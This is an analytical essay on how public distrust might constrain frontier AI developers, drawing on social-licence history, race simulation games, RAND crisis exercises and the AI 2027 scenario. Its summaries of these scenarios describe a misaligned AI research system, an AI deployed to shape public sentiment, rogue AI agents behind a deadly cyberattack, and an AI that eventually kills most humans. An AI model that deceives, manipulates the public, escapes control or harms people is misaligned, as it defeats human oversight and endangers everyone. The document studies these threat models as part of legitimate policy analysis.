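# Public trust as a limit on frontier AI development, in race simulations and in real cases

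## How lost public trust can reach an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. People inside and outside these companies often describe them as racing. The company with the best model tends to attract customers, money and skilled staff, which help it build the next one, and the head of each company can reason that slowing down would only let a less careful competitor take the lead. American and Chinese officials add to the pressure by treating a lead in AI as a matter of national strength. Race dynamics is the usual name for this situation, in which each competitor moves faster than it otherwise would because another may get ahead.

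Treaties, regulation and agreements between companies are the most commonly proposed ways to slow AI development, but public distrust could also slow it. A developer needs money, customers, land, electricity, labour and permission, and the people who provide these can refuse. If they refuse companies that look reckless, caution may be a commercial advantage. If they do not, or if they punish careful and careless companies alike, a company that slows down only loses ground to its competitors. The effect of distrust therefore depends largely on a developer's safety posture, the balance it strikes between caution and speed in what it says and does, and on how private opinions about that posture turn into losses for the company.

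### Trust, legitimacy and social licence

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a developer or a system without being able to check it. Legitimacy is the belief that an organisation has the right to do what it does. Social licence is the continuing, informal acceptance of an activity by the people it affects, who can withdraw that acceptance even when the activity is legal. The three often occur together, but not always.

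Sales figures are poor evidence of trust, because a product can be both widely used and widely distrusted. In 2020, only 27 per cent of Americans believed that genetically modified foods were safe, according to an opinion article in IPS Journal, an online magazine on international politics. Yet more than nine-tenths of the maize and soya that American farmers plant is genetically modified, and Americans still eat it.

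A person can also trust a product but deny that its maker has the right to decide what it does. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, comes close to this position. Frazier (2026) writes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that the documents in which developers set out their models' values work very well, but he objects that no formal democratic oversight shaped them. He thinks the developers' social licence is "already under strain". Better model behaviour would not resolve his objection, because it concerns legitimacy.

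A company can have legal permission for a project but lack social licence. In 1995 Shell had the British government's approval to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy, German motorists boycotted Shell's petrol stations, and in June the company gave up the plan. *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) lists the affair among cases where companies misjudged their social licence and damaged their reputation and sales.

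The difference between the German motorist and the American shopper was salience, meaning how much an issue affects how people vote, what they buy and whether they protest, as distinct from what they say when asked about it. People can hold an opinion without acting on it, so a company can withstand a great deal of low-salience distrust.

### From mining to a scale of acceptance

The mining industry made "social licence" a common phrase. In 1996 a dam holding back waste failed at a Philippine mine of the Canadian company Placer Dome, and toxic mud buried a village. The same year, an American opinion poll ranked mining last of 24 industries, behind tobacco. In *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, Jim Cooney, then an executive at Placer Dome, describes how he brought the phrase into the discussion at a World Bank conference in March 1997.

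Cooney was probably not the first to use the phrase "social licence to operate". Colton, Corscadden and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Projects, Social Licence, Public Acceptance and Regulatory Systems in Canada*, searched the proceedings of a World Bank mining conference held that May, where the phrase had supposedly circulated. They found neither the phrase nor Cooney's name. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found that a Shell director used it in a speech in June 1996 and an Australian banker used it that August, both as if listeners already knew it. The chemical industry was using "licence to operate" with the same meaning by 1993. Vanclay could not establish who coined the longer phrase.

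Two mining consultants, Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, later turned the metaphor into a scale with four levels. At the lowest level, people withhold or withdraw the licence. The next levels are acceptance, approval and finally psychological identification, in which people regard the project as partly their own. A project moves from withdrawal to acceptance when people find it legitimate, to approval when they find it credible (they believe what the company tells them), and to identification when they trust it. The consultants took trust to mean a willingness to be vulnerable to loss through another's actions.

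On this scale, an AI company that lost only trust would drop from identification to approval, where it could still operate. Only the loss of legitimacy would take it below acceptance. But the scale is a consultants' tool, and Colton and colleagues knew of no meaningful peer review of it. Vanclay, who defends the concept of social licence, thinks nobody should try to measure it, and warns that an absence of protest does not show that people have granted it. According to *The Social Licence to Operate*, the most common definition gives special weight to those who can disrupt an organisation's operations or limit its profits. In practice, disapproval constrains a company when it reaches someone who controls something the company needs.

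### Five channels

In 1993 Mark Goyder, who ran an inquiry into British business for the Royal Society of Arts, described what a firm's licence to operate covers. As Vanclay quotes him, it covers the firm's relations with customers, employees and potential employees, suppliers, the community, government, regulators and the providers of capital. For an AI developer, this list reduces to five channels through which lost trust reaches the company: capital, customers, permits and inputs, law, and staff.

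Investors and lenders control capital, and they can act on their doubts within a day if a company's shares trade publicly, or at its next funding round if it raises money privately. This usually makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. For instance, *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks, Davis and colleagues, 2014) reports that the bank Credit Suisse cut its valuation of the Australian energy company AGL by 2.9 per cent to allow for delays after local people opposed a planned gas project. The effect may be much larger for a company whose value depends mostly on its future. The paper cites a study of 19 small gold-mining firms that attributed two-thirds of their market value to how they dealt with the people around them, and one-third to the gold in the ground. Frontier developers are far bigger, but much of their value also rests on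 what they have yet to build. According to the article in IPS Journal, OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more cash than they take in. They could therefore be forced to stop if investors and lenders refused them new money.

Customers can leave within days if they have an alternative. Motorists who avoided Shell only needed another petrol station, but a business that has built its software around one developer's model needs months to switch and may be bound by a contract. Here too, the usual result is lost revenue. The pressure grows when it reaches a large buyer between the public and the producer. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace organised a German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper, and some companies that bought Canadian pulp then asked the mills for a chlorine-free product. Business customers and government agencies are in a similar position in the AI market.

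The third channel is permits and physical inputs, such as land, water and electric power. Local officials, landowners, utilities and protesters act through this channel over months or years, usually causing delay. Simon de Bree, chairman of the Dutch chemical company DSM, complained in 1996 that the industry's poor image made it hard to find building land, obtain permits and use new technologies. The best figures come from mining. Several people whom Franks and colleagues interviewed put the cost of delay at roughly US$20 million a week for a mine costing US$3–5 billion to build. The accounts of one Latin American mine show a similar rate, with a nine-month delay during construction in 2010 adding US$750 million to its costs. Delay can also lead to redesign. In southern Peru, conflict over water helped raise the estimated cost of Anglo American's Quellaveco mine from US$3.3 billion to US$5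 billion.

Franks and colleagues examined 50 mining conflicts, 15 of which led to the project being suspended or abandoned. They had picked prolonged or escalated conflicts, so the share for mines in general must be lower. Opponents succeeded disproportionately during the feasibility and construction stages, before the company had sunk its capital and before revenue gave it and the government a reason to defend the site. An unbuilt data centre is vulnerable to opposition for the same reasons. But a data centre developer refused in one county can try the next, while a mining company has to build where the ore is.

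Law works differently, because it can bind every company at once and stop an activity outright. Legislators, regulators and courts usually need years to act, though a minister with emergency powers may need only days. Distrust can also speed up the ordinary process. In 1988 dioxins, a group of persistent poisons, turned up in shellfish near pulp mills in British Columbia. The province tightened its pollution rules the next year, and in 1991 it ordered the mills to eliminate chlorinated organic discharges by December 2002. The highest discharge at any mill in the province fell from 6.0 kilograms per ton in 1991 to 0.72 in 1998, a much greater fall than in the United States, where no such rule applied. Gunningham and colleagues add that far fewer American mills exported to Europe, so the greater fall must be due to both the law and the German boycott.

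Lost public trust can also reach a developer through its staff. Employees can resign in a day, but it takes years to see that fewer graduates want to join. These losses mostly raise costs and delay work, though employees can sometimes stop a particular project. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and within about two months Google said that it would not renew the contract. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors. AI researchers have more leverage than most employees because they are scarce, but they are also the most likely to believe in the company's purpose, and they may not lose trust in it when the public does.

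A company may change course before any of these channels takes effect, because its managers expect trouble. Gunningham and colleagues studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand and found that they discharged on average 37 per cent of the water pollution that their permits allowed. One mill had spent 13 million dollars on controlling smells because neighbours complained, though no law required it. Managers attributed much of this to social licence. The evidence is mostly the managers' own accounts, drawn from about 70 interviews that also included regulators, activists and others, and the researchers say they could not measure how much pressure each mill was under. Not every firm yielded. One mill with a poor local reputation refused to deal with community groups at all, although local opposition threatened its plans for a waste dump.

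### Germany's nuclear exit

The clearest case of a shutdown by law began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered Germany's seven oldest reactors off the grid for three months. An eighth was already offline because of technical faults. None of the eight restarted, and on 30 June the Bundestag, the German parliament, voted by a large majority to close them permanently and to retire the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. Germany kept the last three running for a few extra months because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, then shut them down on 15 April 2023.

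Widespread public opposition after the Fukushima accident was part of the reason for Germany's nuclear exit, as the article in IPS Journal says, but that opposition was decades old. Germans had fought nuclear projects since the 1970s, and fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident had reached German fields. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had already passed a phase-out law in 2002. Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives in the autumn of 2010 despite strong protest. The Fukushima accident happened a few months later, when an election was due in the state of Baden-Württemberg, and the Greens came out of that election leading the state's governing coalition. Germany could also do without the reactors, at a price, because it had coal, gas and a growing supply of renewable power. France, which depended far more on nuclear electricity, kept its reactors running after Fukushima.

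So the accident drew attention to an old distrust when a law, a party and a substitute were all available. Even then, the state had to compensate four utilities, and in 2021 it agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. The full shutdown took twelve years, although the first order had taken less than a week.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

British food retailers turned against genetically modified food without any parliament having to act first. In 1996, supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled purée of modified tomatoes, and it sold well. The first American shipments of modified soya arrived the same year, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not choose. Campaigns against the technology spread, and in 1998 and 1999 one large retailer after another removed modified ingredients from its own-brand products. Supermarkets stopped selling the tomato purée too. Retailers had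 little reason to resist, since ordinary soya and tomatoes cost them only slightly more and shoppers would not miss the modified ones.

Regulators followed in June 1999, when several European Union member states declared that they would block new approvals. The Union approved no new modified crop between late 1998 and 2004. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules, but by then the ruling made little difference to what farmers could sell. Cultivation of modified crops in Europe has remained almost entirely limited to one type of maize, grown mainly in Spain. Monsanto, the American company most identified with the technology, restructured and rebranded itself after the backlash, as Gunningham and colleagues recount.

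Scientists' support for genetically modified crops did not win over European shoppers. Roughly 88 per cent of the scientists in an American survey regarded modified foods as safe, according to an article in IPS Journal. But in March 1996 the British government admitted, after years of reassurance, that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people through beef, and the public then put little trust in official statements about food safety. Seed companies and farmers got the benefits of the first modified crops, while any risk seemed to fall on the people who ate them. Some European producers were also glad to see American competitors kept out.

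Even after the closure, European farmers went on feeding imported modified soya to their animals, because they had no cheap substitute and shoppers did not see it on the label. Growers in North and South America planted more every year. Distrust kept the technology out of Europe's shops but did not stop its development elsewhere. That is a discouraging precedent for the hope that one country's public could halt a worldwide race.

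### Blame on one company and blame on an industry

Shell and Esso co-owned the Brent Spar, but the boycott fell on Shell, the company named in the campaign. The Fukushima accident, by contrast, affected companies that had played no part in it. A Japanese company ran the plant, yet German utilities lost their reactors.

Spillover is the share of the damage from one company's failure that falls on its competitors. If an accident destroys business worth D across an industry and the spillover is s, the company at fault loses (1 − s)D and its competitors lose sD between them. When s is close to zero, the company at fault bears nearly all the damage, and competitors may even gain as its customers switch to them. If the public or the law punishes five equal companies equally for one company's accident, s is 0.8. Each company then bears a fifth of the damage from every accident, whether its own or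 a competitor's, so it has much less reason to spend on caution and suffers for failures it could not prevent.

High spillover gives companies a motive to police each other. Goyder told British firms in 1993 that each would find its licence affected "by the way in which business as a whole behaves". Chemical producers had already drawn that conclusion. Their Canadian association adopted a common statement of principles, Responsible Care, in 1983, and the American association followed in 1988.

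How far blame spreads seems to depend on whether people can tell the companies apart and whether the fault lies in something they all do. A good reputation helps a company when people can distinguish it from the others. Greenpeace once considered a campaign against one of the pulp mills that Gunningham and colleagues studied, but it met a hostile reception from local people who thought well of the company and moved on to easier targets. Reputation does not help when the fault lies in something every company does. Once German voters had decided against nuclear power itself, the safety record of a particular reactor no longer counted for much.

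## Intelligence Rising: public pressure in 43 games of an AI race

No race to build advanced AI has yet run to its end, so researchers use tabletop exercises to explore how companies and governments might behave in one. People play those organisations, and a facilitator decides what follows from their moves. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures tabletop exercise are two such games. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, which they built to explore how a race might go and to teach players about the risks of advanced AI. They did not set out to study public trust, but their games include companies that talk about safety, a government that faces elections, and a population that reacts late.

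The game grew out of a free-form role-play first tried in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events from that early period, most with very few rules. A five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019 produced the first structured version, and an online version followed in 2020.

### How a game works

Four teams take part: the governments of the United States and China, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). Most teams have two or three players. Each turn represents two years, and a game runs for four to six turns. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

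Every team has a score for each of four resources. Hard power is military force, cyber power is the ability to hack others and resist being hacked, soft power is influence over what others think and do, and budget is money. Teams also have "AI talent", which covers data and computing power as well as researchers.

A turn begins with negotiation. Each team then chooses any two policy actions its players can think of, from lobbying to a naval blockade. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the rules, requires at least one of the two to be public. The other action and any research can be secret. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the actions together, rolling several six-sided dice for an action and counting each five or six as a success. With only two actions for two years, a government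 may have to choose between regulating a new product and answering a rival's military threat.

Teams also assign their talent to research to advance along a technology tree, in which each discovery unlocks later ones. The online version has one branch for systems that handle language and model the world, and another for systems that learn by trial and error. Discoveries let a team develop products and capabilities with fixed rewards. For example, a product that continues a user's text adds one point to the budget, and automated propaganda adds one point of soft power.

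New applications also create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can use actions to reduce. If nobody does, global stability falls. It starts at 7 out of 10 and can drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. If it reaches zero, everyone loses.

The top of the tree is radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe. If it is safe, the team wins, and if not, everyone loses. A team can also win by keeping one of its four resources three points above the next highest score for a full turn. More than one team often reaches the top on the last turn, and each then rolls separately. A single failure causes a bad ending, so two teams, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, would have a 64 per cent chance of a good ending.

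### Where the public comes in

Nobody plays the public. Its opinions affect the game through soft power, American elections and the facilitator's judgement.

Players can use soft power to shape public debate, attract researchers and influence legislation, so a company has some reason to look careful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw at least one team take up the cause of AI safety in almost every game, and they suspect that some did so cynically, to gain soft power. But soft power is a poor measure of trust. A team can raise it with automated propaganda, so a company that most people feared could still have a high score. Soft power can also help a company resist its own government. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may represent a legal challenge by making the two sides compete on soft power. In the later turns, the companies have so much influence and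 money that the American government rarely takes direct control of them.

The United States holds a presidential election every two turns. The facilitator decides the result by rolling dice, taking into account the economy, foreign interference and any unrest over unemployment. The rule does not cover midterm elections, such as those of November 2026.

The game leaves out most of the ways distrust hurts a real company. Neither the slides nor the study describes a rule by which a distrusted company loses customers, investors or building permits, although a facilitator could improvise one. When a company's product does harm, the damage lowers global stability, which all four teams share. This high spillover weakens the players' reason to spend research on safety.

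### What the facilitators saw

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox ran them, sometimes together. They were supposed to record each game's main events on a form afterward, but completed only 17 forms. For the study, Alexander Saeri, a fourth researcher who had run none of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from his own sessions. Each facilitator then wrote down separately what he had learned, and the three sorted their answers into groups. Their findings are therefore mostly recollections, and use words like "often" and "usually" instead of the counts an experiment would provide.

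The players knew far more about AI than the general population. More than half of them worked in AI development or governance in at least 10 games, and more than half were training to do so in another 15. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement work on risks from AI. If concern about AI were enough to make a company cautious, we would expect these players to have run cautious companies.

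Most players raced to build advanced AI. In their 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe firms as "emphasising safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". Companies put most of their research into advancing up the technology tree. As they neared the top, they hurried to fill the gaps in their safety work or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Some players agreed to pause at an earlier stage, which often prevented a catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such caution may be less realistic.

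A company's statements about safety were thus a poor guide to its actions. Deception was common in most games, and secret actions made it easy to hide. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance AI without completing the necessary safety research, then secretly breaks that promise. Rigorous audits might have exposed this kind of cheating, but players rarely prioritized them. Without audits, the public would have had trouble identifying careful companies, even if it wanted to reward them.

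Governments usually reacted to harm that had already happened. Some government players were still busy with misinformation and data rules when companies were trying to automate large parts of the workforce. AI was an issue in American politics from the first or second turn, but voters gave it little weight for most of a typical game. It decided a presidential election in only a few games, and then near the end.

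Elections did not reliably favour caution either. Before a vote, the American team sometimes used its actions only to improve its chances of staying in power. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to break agreements with other countries, and the disruption could be worse if AI had become a major political issue by then. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". This result depends heavily on how players imagined a Republican president, which varied widely. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

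In some games, a government took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think real governments might do the same and return to safety only after a serious accident. None of the four teams in Intelligence Rising has much reason to build a lasting movement like the one against nuclear power in Germany.

### How much the rules decided

Earlier free-form sessions included advocacy groups, think tanks, academics and bodies such as the United Nations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that teams that neither did advanced research nor had direct authority over it had few actions available and seldom changed the outcome much. The structured game kept only the powerful organisations, a focus that Avin and colleagues list among its shortcomings. The public was therefore weak in the 43 games partly because of the choice of teams.

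The early sessions are only weak evidence that outsiders would matter little. The facilitator's view of the world largely determined what a campaign or protest achieved, so if he expected protests to fail, they probably did. The sessions also took place years before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had experience of such systems or reason to organise against the companies that made them.

The slowness of governments has a similar explanation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. They also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, to show players how quickly things might change, but later found the pace surprisingly accurate. A game of four to six turns has room for only two or three presidential elections and leaves new laws and political movements little time to affect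 the race. Still, the government teams were free to regulate early, and the rules alone do not explain why they so seldom did it well.

The players' refusal to delay deployment is also less damning than it first appears. They were playing a game with a winner, and a team that waited on the last turn would never get to use its system. A real company that postpones a release by six months usually keeps its customers and staff. But its managers face pressure from investors, which the game leaves out, so they could be less patient than the players.

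Another problem is that the same three people helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions, and their three accounts are not independent because they regularly exchanged lessons. They would like other teams to develop and run such games so that researchers can compare the results.

Some evidence supports role-play as a forecasting method. Avin and colleagues cite work by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong on predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in another person's position, while groups that acted out the conflict came much closer to the real decisions. This is a reason to take seriously how the companies and governments in Intelligence Rising treated one another. But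 it is little help in predicting how customers, protesters or local officials would act, because nobody played those roles.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government, uses a different format, with no company teams and no winners. Its centre for the study of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) has run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. In a typical American session, 10 to 16 people play the president's senior national security advisers for two hours. They discuss a crisis, learn of a new development, and discuss it again. Many players are current or former officials, so the exercises give some idea of what people in government would think about first.

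*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran four times. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried it out and are spreading around the world. In two of the runs, the players discussed the public's reaction. At first they mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their preferred response. After learning the cause, they thought more broadly, for instance about how people might try to defend themselves against the AI. Their discussion pointed to a need to track the public's mood and its view of the threat.

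The players thus treated public opinion as something to monitor and manage during an emergency. Smith and colleagues list seven issues that were central to the discussions, and none of them is whether people would keep accepting the companies that build such systems. The players wanted those companies as partners because the companies employ most of the experts who could analyse a rogue agent.

Public reaction is absent from the key takeaways of two other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which China starts a US$200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year and an American company then claims to have reached it. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to help American developers. They apparently saw energy rules as a bottleneck, though opponents can also use such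 rules to delay a project. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

The players in these exercises did little about public communication and less about public trust. The format partly explains this. RAND asked them for advice on national security, and in the cyberattack scenario only a week passed between the two turns, which is too short for an election or a new law. Rich Girven of RAND writes that the aim is preparedness, not prediction. The players' limited attention to the public is therefore weak evidence that the public would stay passive in a real crisis.

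*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it. The officials found it more useful to give specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk than to issue broad warnings or stay silent.

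Dealing with the developer was harder, because the government had to admit a mistake and accept the political and economic damage of acting against a company it had promoted. Public funding and government contracts could give ministers leverage to demand more information from the developer. But they also tie the government's reputation to the company's, so ministers may be tempted to protect a developer that the public no longer trusts.

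## Scenarios and games that give public trust a number

Intelligence Rising and RAND's exercises did not score public opinion of a developer, but several other scenarios and games score it or something close to it. The most detailed is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a race between two fictional developers, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published it on 3 April 2025 and said they were trying to predict events, not recommend a course of action.

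### OpenBrain's approval rating

In the story, OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its own research and keeps the best ones for itself. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. The public first hears of it in October, when an insider leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. The authors give these figures for public opinion along the way:

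| Date in the story | Public opinion | What happens to OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | The Defense Department gives it more work |
| July 2027 | 25% approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove, 15% are unsure (net −35) | It releases a very successful product |
| August 2027 | Net rating falls towards −40 | The White House backs it in the race against China |
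| October 2027, after the leak | 20% name AI as the country's most important problem | Congress issues subpoenas, and officials join its management |
| March 2028, in one of two endings | Net rating around −20 | Presidential candidates promise to be tough on its leaders |

For most of 2027, OpenBrain is deeply unpopular, but this does it very little harm. Customers want Agent-3-mini, which it releases in July and which is far better than anything its competitors sell. A tenth of Americans, most of them young, consider an AI a close friend. Investors pour billions into start-ups that build on such models. Competitors lobby for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but the company already has the President's support. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Congress and the courts don't stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President,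 and too poorly informed.

Secrecy also protects the company from customers who might boycott a system if it were sold and voters who might object if they had heard of it. In January 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release a system called Agent-2. It presents this as the responsible choice and looks cautious to outsiders, but it mainly wants to use the system for its own research, and the decision helps it go faster.

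OpenBrain's rating was already close to −40 before the leak, so disapproval alone cannot explain why the government acts in October. The leak gives people new information and draws more attention to AI. After it, a fifth of Americans in the scenario call AI the country's most important problem. When McGuire checked Gallup's list of such problems for *The Coming AI Backlash*, AI was not on it. By March 2028 OpenBrain's rating has recovered to about −20, but AI is the first thing on voters' minds and most of them want it to stop. A game that tracked only approval would show the pressure on OpenBrain easing just as AI became the main issue in an election.

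### What disapproval changes in the two endings

After the leak, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. It settles for a joint committee of officials and company leaders, which votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and in the other it votes 6–4 to continue. Public opinion is the same in both up to the vote, so humanity's future in the story depends on two members' votes.

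In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the committee's own fears decide the vote. OpenBrain brings in outside safety researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and trains a more transparent replacement. The new system multiplies the speed of AI research by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. This is the story's clearest case of distrust changing what a developer does.

But the slowdown is short, and OpenBrain comes out of it stronger. To keep America ahead of China, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five closest American competitors. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, and its share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 per cent. By February 2028 the company is worth $10 trillion. The spillover from its failure is greater than 1, because its competitors lose their projects and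 the company at fault gains. In the story, the backlash delays superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, by about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028.

Disapproval has more effect on what politicians say. The Vice President runs for President on having prevented OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence. In May the government announces that superhuman AI exists, and OpenBrain releases a version instructed to improve public sentiment about AI. A treaty with China follows in July. The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, leads by five points in September and wins easily. The recovery comes partly from real changes, such as the treaty and more government openness about what it is doing. OpenBrain's AI may also have contributed, though it is a poor basis for judging whether OpenBrain deserves trust.

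In the race ending, OpenBrain announces new safety measures, but they are quick fixes that only make the warning signs go away. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate, but the President refuses because America is winning. The public mood still improves, because the economy booms and nothing terrible happens. People trust the AI more each week until mid-2030, when it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

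*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the other ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". If that is right, a backlash like the one in October 2027 would either fail to win the vote or win it and change little. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote both endings, say they do not endorse many of the choices in either. In July 2026 they recommended an international deal with a verified slowdown by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under such a deal, development would take many years, perhaps a decade.

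### How much the approval figures can bear

The authors give no derivation for exact approval ratings such as −35, though they explain at length how they forecast coding ability, computing power and the speed of research. They also warn that their uncertainty rises substantially after 2026, and every rating in the story is for a later date. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to be true, but that working out a specific one can be useful even if it is unlikely.

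Kokotajlo's record is some reason to take the scenario seriously. In 2021 he wrote a shorter one that correctly anticipated several technical developments and American controls on chip exports. But forecasting technology and trade policy well is weak evidence that someone can forecast what voters will do.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, have so far graded only its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress that year ran at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. It graded no approval or protest figures because the story has none for 2025.

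Their result still affects the later figures. July 2027 is 27 months after the scenario's publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, those 27 months become about 41, which moves the rating of −35 to around September 2028, shortly before a presidential election. The leak moves to early 2029, after the election, so voters would have no early chance to punish anyone for it. These dates assume that public opinion changes in step with the technology. It may not, because an accident or a wave of lay-offs could turn people against AI long before any system resembles Agent-4.

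Lifland and Kokotajlo also found the race closer than they had expected. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but they estimated the real lead among the top American companies at two months or less. Distrust might then matter more than in the scenario, since customers who dislike the leading company can switch to a product that is nearly as good. Caution is also riskier, because a company that pauses for three months could fall from first place to last.

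AI 2027 predicts that 10,000 people will protest in Washington in late 2026, which is the first of the figures that anyone can check. In January 2026 the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, invited readers to forecast the year's public opinion, along with benchmark scores and revenues. Dated forecasts like these test the authors' view of the public better than the story's internal logic does, however careful that logic is.

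The group also runs a tabletop exercise about the race, and it wrote the scenario using roughly 25 of these sessions and comments from more than 100 people. The group says the sessions forced it to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI, and gave it a better sense of the strategic situation. Role-play does have this benefit, because somebody playing the President has to decide whether to fire the chief executive, while a writer can just say that "the government responds". But since the sessions were used to write the scenario, they are not independent support for it. Players who have read the scenario may also reproduce its plot, including a public that complains for months without effect.

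### Contrary Sim: a careful company with a short runway

Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim* is a game set in the world of AI 2027. Five teams play the American government, China, OpenBrain, a safety-focused competitor called Prometheus AI, and a coalition of the European Union, Britain and their allies. The game has six rounds, each representing about six months. In each round, teams have two minutes to talk openly, two to make private deals and two to submit one to three secret actions in ordinary language. A language model acts as game master: it reads the actions, writes what happens next and updates each team's four private scores, which run from 0 to 100. The team with the highest combined score wins.

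Prometheus is the more interesting company here, because its players must show that safe AI can succeed commercially. The briefing for the team, *Prometheus AI*, gives it these starting scores:

- Alignment quality, the actual safety of its systems: 75.
- Capability parity, its closeness to OpenBrain's best models: 55.
- Policy influence, its ability to shape regulation: 65.
- Funding runway, how long it can last without much more revenue: 45.

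If parity falls below 40, Prometheus no longer counts as a frontier developer. If its runway falls below 25, it must raise money at a lower valuation, lay people off or sell itself. The rules give +12 and −8 as examples of how a score might change in a round. At −8 a round, parity would fall from 55 to 39 in two rounds, and Prometheus would drop out of the frontier. Its runway would fall to 21 after three. Prometheus has no comparable threshold for safety, so it could let alignment quality drop by 30 points without an automatic penalty.

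These thresholds largely determine whether a cautious strategy can succeed. The company's runway shrinks unless it ships commercial products, and the board wants at least $5 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027. The briefing lists the company's reputation for safety as an asset that carries weight with regulators and the public, but it includes no rule that makes customers pay more or investors wait longer because they trust Prometheus. Players also read in it that "the moral high ground doesn't pay salaries." When a cautious team loses, the result therefore mostly reflects the designers' assumptions.

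Honesty is risky for Prometheus too. According to the briefing, publishing an alarming discovery might crash the whole industry, but if the company keeps quiet, it becomes what it used to criticise. With spillover this high, a careful developer has a financial reason to keep quiet about dangers, even those it finds in a competitor's work.

OpenBrain has no trust score. Its briefing, *OpenBrain*, starts the team with 80 for its lead in capability, 60 for revenue, 55 for freedom from regulation and 65 for keeping its staff. Distrust could lower the last three scores indirectly, if customers leave, regulators step in, or researchers move to Prometheus for ethical reasons. The briefing describes one way the public could affect the company, a bad headline that leads Congress to pass emergency legislation. If the score for freedom from regulation falls below 30, the government has in effect nationalised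 OpenBrain.

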